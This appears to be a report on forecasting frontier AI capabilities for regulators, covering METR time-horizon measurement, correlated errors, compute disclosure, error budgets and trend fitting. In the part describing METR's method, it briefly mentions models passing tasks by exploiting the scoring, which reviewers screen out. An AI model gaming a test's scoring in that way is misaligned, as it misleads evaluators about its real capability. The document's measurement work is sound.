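Published examples show losses of this size. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI models used as judges provided 2.18 effective votes, with an average correlation of 0.39. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, at a correlation of about 0.52. These correlations concern answers to individual questions, but a forecaster needs the correlation between models' departures from a capability trend. That correlation may be quite different, and a handful of models is too few to estimate it precisely. Trying several values of *r* is better than borrowing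 one from another field.

### What changes for a trend

The formula applies to an average, but a forecast of the frontier depends on a slope. If a fault in the test halves every model's measured time horizon, every point on the chart drops by one doubling and the slope stays the same. The scatter around the trend does not reveal this shared error because it moves all models' readings together.

If every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*, the variance of a straight-line slope is

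σ² × (1 − *r*) ÷ Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²,

where *t* is each model's release date and *t̄* the average date. At a correlation of 0.5, that is half the variance that independent errors of the same size would produce. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 15 models as 1.9 when estimating growth. The level is another matter. If models are one doubling more capable than their readings, they reach the danger level one doubling sooner, which is four months on the best estimate in the earlier example.

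Errors that change over time distort a trend's estimated slope. In March, METR (2026) found a mistake in its own method. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier ones less, so the trend's slope fell as well as its level. Successive versions of a model also tend to fall on the same side of the trend line, which can look like a change in the rate of progress.

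Suppose 15 models came out in five batches of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each batch and none between batches. Each batch then counts as 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 independent models, so the slope is estimated from the equivalent of 7.5. With a correlation near 1 within each batch, the equivalent would be about five. The release dates matter as much as the number of models because the sum in the formula grows as the dates spread out, so 15 models from a single month would provide almost no information about growth.

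### Why withheld data mislead

A forecaster whose table has gaps might drop the incomplete rows or fill the gaps with typical values. Both methods can work if the data are missing at random, meaning that the chance a figure is missing does not depend on the figure itself once we account for everything we can see about the model.

Developers' choices violate that condition. A company has more reason to hide its training compute when disclosure would reveal an expensive new approach to competitors or show that the model exceeds a legal threshold. Disclosure has also declined. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts that OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed research paper but withheld GPT-4's architecture and training compute. Costa likewise concluded that a forecaster cannot safely ignore the reasons for the gaps.

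Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and developers stop disclosing compute above 10^26 FLOP. The published figures will level off just below 10^26 however fast the real runs grow. A forecaster who fills the gaps with the average of the disclosed figures will conclude that growth has stopped. Collecting more disclosed figures will not correct this, since they all fall below the same threshold. The forecaster has to use outside evidence about the undisclosed runs or show how the forecast changes across the full range of plausible values for their compute. A regulator can also require developers to report the missing figures.

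### Disclosure duties

Compute disclosure is the easiest remedy because developers already have the figure. In Costa's sample, all 19 closed systems without a compute estimate have a METR time horizon, so disclosure alone would raise the number of complete rows from 7 to 26. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which assesses companies' openness, gives a usable list of requests: compute for the final training run, compute including experiments, the time taken, and the type and amount of hardware. An inspector can use the time and hardware to check the compute figure for the final run. A regulator should also ask for separate compute figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning now adds so much capability.

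Developers will reasonably object that these figures are trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect their intellectual property, although this makes it harder for researchers and policymakers to study their models. Anthropic, for example, gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material.

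A regulator could work the same way, keeping exact figures confidential and publishing the resulting trend. With so few developers, though, a published average can reveal confidential figures. If only two companies contribute, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

Reporting lines also give developers an incentive to stay just below them. If duties and disclosure both begin at 10^26 FLOP, a developer can avoid both by planning a run of 9 × 10^25, and the regulator loses data on runs near the trigger, where it needs them. The reporting line should therefore be well below the trigger level, perhaps at a tenth of it, and the report should be short enough that developers have little reason to avoid it. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a line at 10^25 instead of 10^26 would cover about three times as many models by the end of 2026. That would mean many more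 reports, but a report with a few numbers in it costs little compared with a training run of that size.

### A panel of models that testers can run again

Linking two versions of a test properly takes more common systems than the seven Costa had. With seven, Costa could reliably detect that a slope differed from 1 only if the difference was about 25 percent or more. Costa projects that detecting a 10 percent difference with 80 percent probability would take about 31 common systems for METR's test and 23 for the MMLU comparison, assuming the same noise and spread of scores as before. A regulator might need fewer if it chose systems from several developers and across the whole range of old scores. That would also avoid relying on two versions of GPT-4 for the bottom of the scale.

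METR needs one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model, so a panel of 31 models would take about 31,000 runs on the new version alone. One team evaluating them in sequence would need seven months to more than a year. METR says its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases. A regulator that wants a panel will have to pay for it, and should preferably give some of the money to a second organisation that writes its own tasks.

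Some old models also can't be retested because they are no longer publicly available. This is partly why METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had covered in the first version of its tests. A law could require developers to keep retired models accessible to official testers for several years.

Open-weight models make a panel much easier to maintain, because testers can store them and run them on their own machines whenever the test changes, without showing the tasks to a developer. All 35 in Costa's sample already have compute estimates, so testing them would add up to 35 complete rows. They are also fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026 on its general capability index, which is one doubling at the pace of the earlier example. The lag varies by subject, and Epoch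 AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The panel still needs a few closed models, because a new version of a test is usually meant to measure the most capable models, and none of those are open-weight yet.

### A cautious default for missing figures

Some developers will refuse to disclose, or will disclose too little. The regulator can then presume that the missing figure is the highest plausible one, and apply the heavier duties, unless the developer proves otherwise. This gives a developer whose true figure is lower a reason to reveal it.

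The presumption needs a factual basis, and estimates of developers' computing capacity can supply one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five of the largest frontier developers. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could use at most about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a 90-day run. The regulator would presume that an undisclosed run of that length used more than 10^26 FLOP. A start-up with 1,000 such chips could reach only 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so the presumption would not apply to it. An inspector would still have to check for rented chips and longer runs.

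This default is suitable for assigning duties but should not be used in the forecast. Suppose a model with undisclosed compute used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the regulator enters 7.8 × 10^26. The model then appears to have needed almost four times as much compute as it did to reach its measured capability. If the regulator uses that figure to estimate how much compute a dangerous model needs, the estimate and the trigger level will both be too high, and a dangerous model could fall below the trigger. The forecast should instead use the whole range of plausible compute for that model.

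## Estimating the error in the measurement

Test scores need a range, just as estimates of undisclosed compute do, even when the tester publishes a single figure. The model in the earlier example with a measured time horizon of 8 hours could have a true horizon of 4 hours or 16. A regulator has to know how the testers arrived at a figure to judge how far off it might be.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

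METR begins by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can, and timing them. They have about five years' experience on average. One task, speeding up a Python program for testing trades, takes a programmer about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian note in their October reanalysis that METR had no usable times for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

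The AI model then attempts each task six times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes older measurements that used about eight attempts per task. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and reviewers look for passes the model got by exploiting the scoring.

METR next fits a curve of success against task length. If a task takes people time *t*, the predicted chance that the model succeeds is

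*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*).

METR picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks gets a weight of 1 ÷ √*n*, so a large family doesn't dominate the fit.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon in March 2026, at about 12 hours. Its *β* works out at roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts its odds of success by a third. The curve predicts 60 percent success on 6-hour tasks and 40 percent on 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the success rate changes the time horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 60 percent of 12-hour tasks instead of 50 percent, with the same slope, its time horizon would have been about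 24 hours.

METR calculates its interval with a bootstrap, which reuses the data to simulate repeating the measurement. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within families and attempts within tasks in the same way. It refits the curve and repeats the process many times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval shows how much the estimate might change with a different set of tasks of the same kind, but it leaves out any error that every such set would share.

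More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the interval very little, so a tester with money to spare should usually spend it on more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the attempts had been independent.

### Why the intervals stretch upward

In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Less capable models have much more even intervals.

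| AI model | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Doublings below the estimate | Doublings above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 0.9 | 1.8 |

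*The first three rows are METR's January 2026 figures, from before it corrected its curve fitting. The doublings for Mythos Preview start from 16 hours.*

The upper end of the interval depends on the tasks a model fails. A model in the middle of the test's range fails plenty of longer tasks, so every bootstrap sample contains many failures. A model near the top fails only a few, and a sample that happens to omit them produces a curve that doesn't fall to 50 percent until far beyond the longest task. The lower end is more secure because it depends on successes at shorter tasks, which are numerous. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the upper ends of 55 and 66 hours depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues raise this limit, but the problem will return as models approach the new one.

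A forecaster should enter the Mythos Preview reading of 16 hours as a lower limit, because treating it as exact would understate recent growth if the true figure is higher. The reading may also understate the capability of the released model. Alexander Barry notes that METR tested an early checkpoint (a copy saved before the release), which seems to have been notably less capable than the version Anthropic launched in April.

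### What changes when METR makes other choices

In a March 2026 note on how much its measurements depend on its own decisions, METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so whichever kind of task happens to be common at a given length strongly affects the measurements there.

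METR has made 34 of its tasks public. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, or 0.7 doublings. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research problems that involve optimization, which Opus 4.6 does particularly well. It passed four of them on 86 to 100 percent of attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, managed 0 to 50 percent. A regulator therefore can't treat either 12 hours or 7 as the true horizon without knowing how much optimization work matters to the danger it has in mind.

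The shape of the fitted curve can give a better model a shorter time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. The fit therefore flattens the whole curve to allow for them, which moves the 50 percent point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent, or 0.6 doublings. The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks uses the same slope for all AI models and puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours.

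METR is least certain about errors in the human times. It estimates that 80 percent of single timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Most of the long tasks rely on estimates. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number whose times are too high, so the errors don't simply cancel, and a model that passes those overestimated tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it has completed.

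This noise cannot be removed from the data, so METR estimated its effect by adding more. It created 200 data sets at each of several levels of extra noise, fitted the curve to each, and measured how the average horizon rose with the noise. It then extended that trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36 percent below the uncorrected figure. The correction is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

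These corrections overlap, so applying them all one after another would be a mistake. After the noise correction, four different curves put Opus 4.6 between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so the choice of curve matters much less. Leaving out the public tasks as well gives 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's standard curve, at the very bottom of the published interval. METR says reasonable choices generally stay inside its intervals, and that is only just true here.

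Some corrections raise the estimated time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer than the time they spent on it, which raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Thomas Kwa of METR defends leaving failures out on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Both choices are defensible, and the resulting estimates differ by about half a doubling.

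### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Counting progress in doublings suggests that each doubling is equally hard for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from which AI systems passed it, then comparing that difficulty with the time humans take to do the task. Difficulty rises with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely changes. Both GPT-4 readings fall in that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

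The curve in the reanalysis predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' estimated horizons moved outside METR's original intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes recent estimates.

A regulator has more reason to worry about tasks longer than the current ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could again be unusually flat or steep there, and that checks which assume a straight line would not detect it. In the earlier example, the danger level is 64 hours, three doublings above the best model's 8. If difficulty is nearly flat between those lengths, a modest improvement could take a model from 8 hours to 64 at once. If it is steep, the regulator would have extra time. The reliability of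 a safety margin measured in doublings therefore depends on how reliable the test's tasks are at those lengths.

### Random error, shared error and the gap to real risk

Random error affects each model's reading separately. It includes luck in individual attempts and a model's peculiar strengths, such as Opus 4.6's at optimization. Shared error, which shifts every reading alike, could arise because the people METR timed were slower than the professionals a regulator has in mind. In doublings,

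reading = true time horizon + shared error + random error.

An example with five invented models shows which of these can be detected from the data. The trend line through their readings doubles every four months and reaches 8 hours today.

| Invented AI model | Months since release | Reading | True horizon if every reading is half what it should be | Doublings from the trend line, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
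| A | 16 | 37 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes | +0.3 |
| B | 12 | 45 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | −0.4 |
| C | 8 | 1 hour 52 minutes | 3 hours 44 minutes | −0.1 |
| D | 4 | 4 hours 36 minutes | 9 hours 12 minutes | +0.2 |
| E | 0 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 0.0 |

Both sets of horizons lie equally far from their trend lines, and we could not tell which set is right by testing more models in the same way. The departures from the line have a standard deviation (their typical size) of √((0.3² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ÷ 3), or 0.32 doublings. We divide by three rather than five because we estimated two quantities, the line's level and slope, from the same five observations.

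Real readings show much the same pattern. ErnestScribbler added a systematic error to the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people. Time horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, the error would vary with task length and could change the doubling time too, but this possibility remains untested.

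METR's published intervals combine random error with error shared across models, since all the models face the same tasks. Kwa notes that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual measurements. METR's second test version is not an independent check on the first, because the two share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

Even a perfectly measured test score can differ from the real-world risk. Kwa reports that when METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats time horizons on mathematics problems as summaries of one test, which depend on how long humans took and the mix of tasks. Judgment is another weak point. According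 to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November tests useful. More tasks of the existing kind would narrow METR's intervals but wouldn't close the gap between score and risk, so the regulator has to collect evidence on the dangerous work itself, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

### Adding the errors up

Errors in a time horizon multiply, so on a logarithmic scale they add. If they are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add as well:

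σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

The regulator first converts each error to a standard deviation in doublings. A 95 percent range on a bell curve extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, so an error of up to a factor of two has a standard deviation of log₂(2) ÷ 1.96 = 0.51 doublings.

ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened METR's intervals by 14 percent. When independent errors are combined, the larger one mostly determines the total, so even a sizable second error widens the intervals only a little. Adding an independent error of 0.28 to one of 0.51 gives √(0.51² + 0.28²) = 0.58, which is 14 percent more than 0.51. The uncertainty in human times is therefore more than half as large as the error METR already counts.

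The formula understates the total if errors tend to move in the same direction. Two independent errors of 0.5 combine to 0.71, but if they always move together they combine to 1.0. When the likely direction of an error is known, the regulator should first adjust the estimate and then enter only the remaining uncertainty in the formula.

### The same method for compute

An outsider can estimate undisclosed training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. Suppose, with invented figures, that the outsider knows the number of chips and the share achieved to within a factor of 1.5 either way, and the length to within a factor of 1.3, each with 95 percent probability. The standard deviations are then 0.30, 0.30 and 0.19 doublings. The combined standard deviation is 0.46 doublings, which puts the estimate within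 a factor of about 1.9 either way with 95 percent probability. The developer's own records would remove nearly all of this error.

Records can't remove the drift in how much capability a given amount of compute produces. By Epoch AI's estimates given earlier, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, which is 1.7 to 4.8 doublings of efficiency over two years. If that is a 95 percent range, the middle is 3.25 doublings and the standard deviation is 0.80. This error grows in proportion to time, because a forecaster who underestimates the annual rate repeats the mistake every year.

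For a model trained two years from now with an estimated 10^26 FLOP, the two errors combine to a standard deviation of 0.92 doublings. Matching that model with today's methods would take about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 95 percent range of 2.7 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^27. If the developer disclosed the exact compute, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.80. Disclosure is still worth having because nobody can measure the drift without accurate compute figures, but it can't keep an old compute threshold accurate.

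Test scores can help track the drift if the regulator separates capability from both compute and measurement error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the usual ways of estimating capabilities from many test scores often just measure the models' size. Kearns's alternative assumes that size affects capability and capability affects the scores, and it accounts for measurement error separately. It predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately than a method that ignored measurement error.

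### A form for the error budget

An error budget lists every source of error, its size and the basis for that size. The one below is for a hypothetical model, E, with a reading of 8 hours. Some entries rest on judgment, and leaving one of these blank has the same effect as setting it to zero. Several people should each write down their figures for these entries before they confer, and the regulator should publish the reasons for the figures.

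The budget splits the usual factor-of-two error into a random part, which can be no larger than the scatter implies, and a shared part of √(0.51² − 0.32²) = 0.40. The factor of four for the gap between the measurement and real risk is a modest guess, given differences of a factor of 40 or more between kinds of work.

Model E's range widens as more entries are included. The scatter alone gives a horizon of about 5 to 12 hours, and the usual factor of two gives 4 to 16. All the test's errors together give 2.5 to 26 hours. If we also include the gap between the test and real risk, the model could be as dangerous as the test would suggest for a horizon of 1.3 to 49 hours. The entries based mainly on measurement account for only about a fifth of the total variance, so a regulator who wants a narrower range should first study the dangerous work directly and time more people on long tasks.

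| Source of error | Random or shared? | Standard deviation in doublings | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in attempts and models' peculiar strengths | Random | 0.32 | Measured, from the scatter |
| Choice of tasks | Shared | 0.40 | Measured, from the bootstrap after removing the scatter |
| Noise in individual task times | Shared | 0.28 | Measured, from the widening of the intervals |
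| Shape of the curve | Shared | 0.17 | Range measured (a factor of 1.5 from lowest to highest); equal weight within it judged |
| Systematic error in human times | Shared | 0.61 | Judged (up to a factor of 2.3 either way) |
| Tested version differs from the released one | Random | 0 | Judged (assumed to be the same version) |
| **All errors in the test** | | **0.86** | |
| Gap between the test and real-world risk | Shared | 1.02 | Judged (up to a factor of 4 either way) |
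| **Total** | | **1.34** | |

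## Forecasting from a few points

A regulator with an error budget knows roughly how far off a measurement of today's best model could be. But the trigger will apply to later models, and forecasting them adds more error because there are few past models to extrapolate from.

The remaining examples use five new invented models, V to Z, released four months apart. Their time horizons appear in hours and in doublings from one hour, so 16 hours is 4 doublings.

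| Invented AI model | Release month | Time horizon | In doublings from 1 hour | Value on the fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| W | 4 | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.9 | 1.01 | −0.11 |
| X | 8 | 4 hours 55 minutes | 2.3 | 2.00 | +0.30 |
| Y | 12 | 6 hours 58 minutes | 2.8 | 2.99 | −0.19 |
| Z | 16 | 16 hours | 4.0 | 3.98 | +0.02 |

### A line and its prediction interval

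The usual statistical fit is the straight line that makes the squared differences in the last column add up to as little as possible. If *t* is a model's release month and *y* its time horizon in doublings, the slope of that line is

Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ Σ(*t* − *t̄*)² = 39.6 ÷ 160 = 0.2475 doublings a month,

which is a doubling time of 4.0 months. The squared differences add up to 0.139. Dividing by three, as before, and taking the square root gives a typical scatter *s* of 0.215 doublings.

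Twelve months after model Z is month 28. The line is then at 0.02 + 0.2475 × 28 = 6.95 doublings, or about 124 hours. The prediction interval around that estimate is

6.95 ± *q* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (28 − *t̄*)² ÷ Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²).

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own scatter, and 1/*n* for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and grows as the forecast gets further from the data. Here the three terms are 1, 0.2 and 2.5, so uncertainty about the slope contributes about two-thirds of the variance.

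The multiplier *q* comes from Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the scatter itself being estimated from a few points. Five points can easily line up by luck. If the sample scatter is 0.215, the true scatter could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.63. For a 90 percent interval, a bell curve would give a *q* of 1.645, but Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom (five points minus the two quantities we estimated) gives 2.353. The interval is then 63 to 243 hours, compared with 77 to 198 using the bell curve's multiplier.

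| Months after model Z | Best estimate | 90 percent prediction interval | Doublings either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 10 to 25 hours | 0.64 |
| 6 | 44 hours | 26 to 76 hours | 0.79 |
| 12 | 124 hours | 63 to 243 hours | 0.97 |
| 24 | 969 hours | 368 to 2,550 hours | 1.40 |

If a regulator sets the danger level at 64 hours, the best estimate is that the frontier will reach it 8.2 months after model Z comes out. The upper edge of the interval reaches 64 hours at 5.1 months and the lower edge at 12.1 months. If safeguards take 12 months to prepare and work on them begins when model Z comes out, there is about a 95 percent chance that they will be late.

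### What the interval leaves out

This interval is correct only if the readings have no shared error and the line stays straight.

If the test measures every horizon at half its true length, as in the earlier example, models reach a true horizon of 64 hours when their measured horizon is 32. That happens 4.1 months after model Z instead of 8.2. In the earlier error budget, the test's shared errors have a combined standard deviation of 0.80 doublings. Adding them widens the 12-month interval from 63–243 hours to roughly 40–390.

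We can allow for a bend by adding a term in *t*² to the line. The best estimate for month 28 then falls to 88 hours, because the five points happen to curve very slightly downward. The 90 percent interval becomes 3 to 2,500 hours. The lower end is absurd, since model Z already manages 16 hours, but the interval shows how little we can learn about a bend from five models. The first interval was so narrow because we assumed a straight line.

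The shape of a trend matters less in short forecasts. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Two doublings then take 7.6 months, compared with 8 if the doubling time were constant, which is a negligible difference for a regulator. Six doublings take 18.7 months instead of 24.

### An S-curve that fitted better

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that growth might already be levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons:

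*h* = *c* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))).

Here *c* is the ceiling, *k* sets the steepness and *m* is the inflection, the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest in hours per month. Long before then, the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. If we double the ceiling and move the inflection one doubling time later, the early part of the curve hardly changes, so we cannot tell from early models where the ceiling is.

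Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 models, each among the best when it appeared, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put theirs at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favors the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimizing squared errors in minutes, whereas METR had minimized squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this difference made the comparison unfair. They also tested the curve on the same models they had fitted it to. Minimizing squared errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit. A 10 percent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, counts about a thousand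 times as much as a 10 percent error on the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. The bend in the curve therefore depends mostly on the five models with horizons of about an hour or more.

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. In a second analysis, they treated capability as the product of a base model and its reasoning, meaning its training to work through problems step by step. Each part followed its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last one levels off. On this view, past growth looked exponential because reasoning arrived just as gains in base models were fading, and growth will end unless there is another breakthrough. The proof does not establish whether there will be one, and they left that question to others.

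Later readings exceeded the simple S-curve's ceiling. METR's readings around the inflection were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, which imply a midpoint of about 100 minutes and a ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already scored 4.8 hours on the same version of the test, but its interval began at 1.8 hours, so the result did not rule out the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and the early Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16, with an interval starting at 8.5. The switch to a new version of the test cannot explain these results, because it raised GPT-5's reading by 55 percent, and the same increase would lift the ceiling to about six hours at most.

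The two-part version's projection was also too low. It matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. At METR's seven-month doubling time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have grown to only about six hours by July. The exponential had a better shape than the S-curve, but it grew too slowly.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they were right about that. But a regulator who set the danger level at 8 hours and relied only on their simple S-curve would have concluded that models would never reach it, when in fact models passed it the same month.

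### From seven months to 3.6

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. METR added that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but based this on only six models. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 210 days historically.

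Six points are weak evidence partly because they cover a short time. If models come out at a steady pace, halving the period cuts Σ(*t* − *t̄*)² to about an eighth, which raises the standard error of the slope 2.8-fold. A longer period gives a steadier estimate but averages over any recent change.

METR's figures from January 2026 show how much the trend depends on the starting year. The last column shows each trend extended from Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, to the end of 2026.

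| Models included | Version of the test | Doubling time in days (95 percent interval) | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | Old | 196 (162 to 223) | 20 hours |
| 2023 onward | Old | 165 (129 to 211) | 26 hours |
| 2024 onward | Old | 109 | 62 hours |
| 2023 onward | New | 131 (107 to 161) | 45 hours |
| 2024 onward | New | 89 | 124 hours |

All five forecasts start from the same AI model and use overlapping data, yet the highest is six times the lowest. A forecaster who picks the starting year after seeing these results can get almost any answer between the lowest and the highest.

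Some of the apparent speed-up could come from the scale. Fithian found a nearly flat range between 2 and 30 minutes, which models would have moved through quickly even if the underlying pace hadn't changed. But growth was still fast after models left that range. Horizons rose from one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every 3.3 months. Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is consistent with doubling times of two to five months, which are still shorter than seven months.

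Other tests gave mostly similar results. Epoch AI compared several curve shapes on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted each of these three measures well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

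*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the January figures of 89 and 131 days for the new test. The update confirms that growth has stayed much faster than the original seven-month doubling, but it is not evidence of another speed-up since January. A 16-hour frontier would reach 64 hours in about seven months if it doubled every 3.6 months, compared with 14 months if it doubled every seven.

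### A forecast for the end of 2026

In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast that a regulator could easily have relied on. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied that the longest time horizon would be slightly under 20 hours at the end of 2026, but Cotra raised her median to about 24 in case the recent faster growth was real. She put a 20 percent chance on under 15 hours and a 20 percent chance on over 40.

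Seven weeks later, she guessed the figure would be over 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had come out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally because its interval was wide, but the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the test's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

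The January range was too narrow. A bell curve fitted, in doublings, to its upper half gives only about a 1 percent chance of exceeding 100 hours. The trends METR published two weeks later for models from 2024 onward implied 62 hours on the old test and 124 on the new one. A forecaster who thought the faster trend had even a one-in-four chance of continuing would have needed a much higher upper end.

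Her revision may have gone too far the other way. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take about a 40-hour work week, which is at the top of her January range and well short of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks and developers have released stronger models. Still, she revised her forecast after a single measurement, and the top of its interval was more than eight times the bottom.

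*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also overshot METR's measurement. It converted Mythos Preview's gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, into 2.86 doublings of time horizon. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that gives 87 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for an early version of Mythos Preview was 55 hours. The released model was probably better than the one METR tested, so the true overestimate may be smaller, but converting one measure into another adds error that forecasters have to account for.

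### Faster progress at Anthropic

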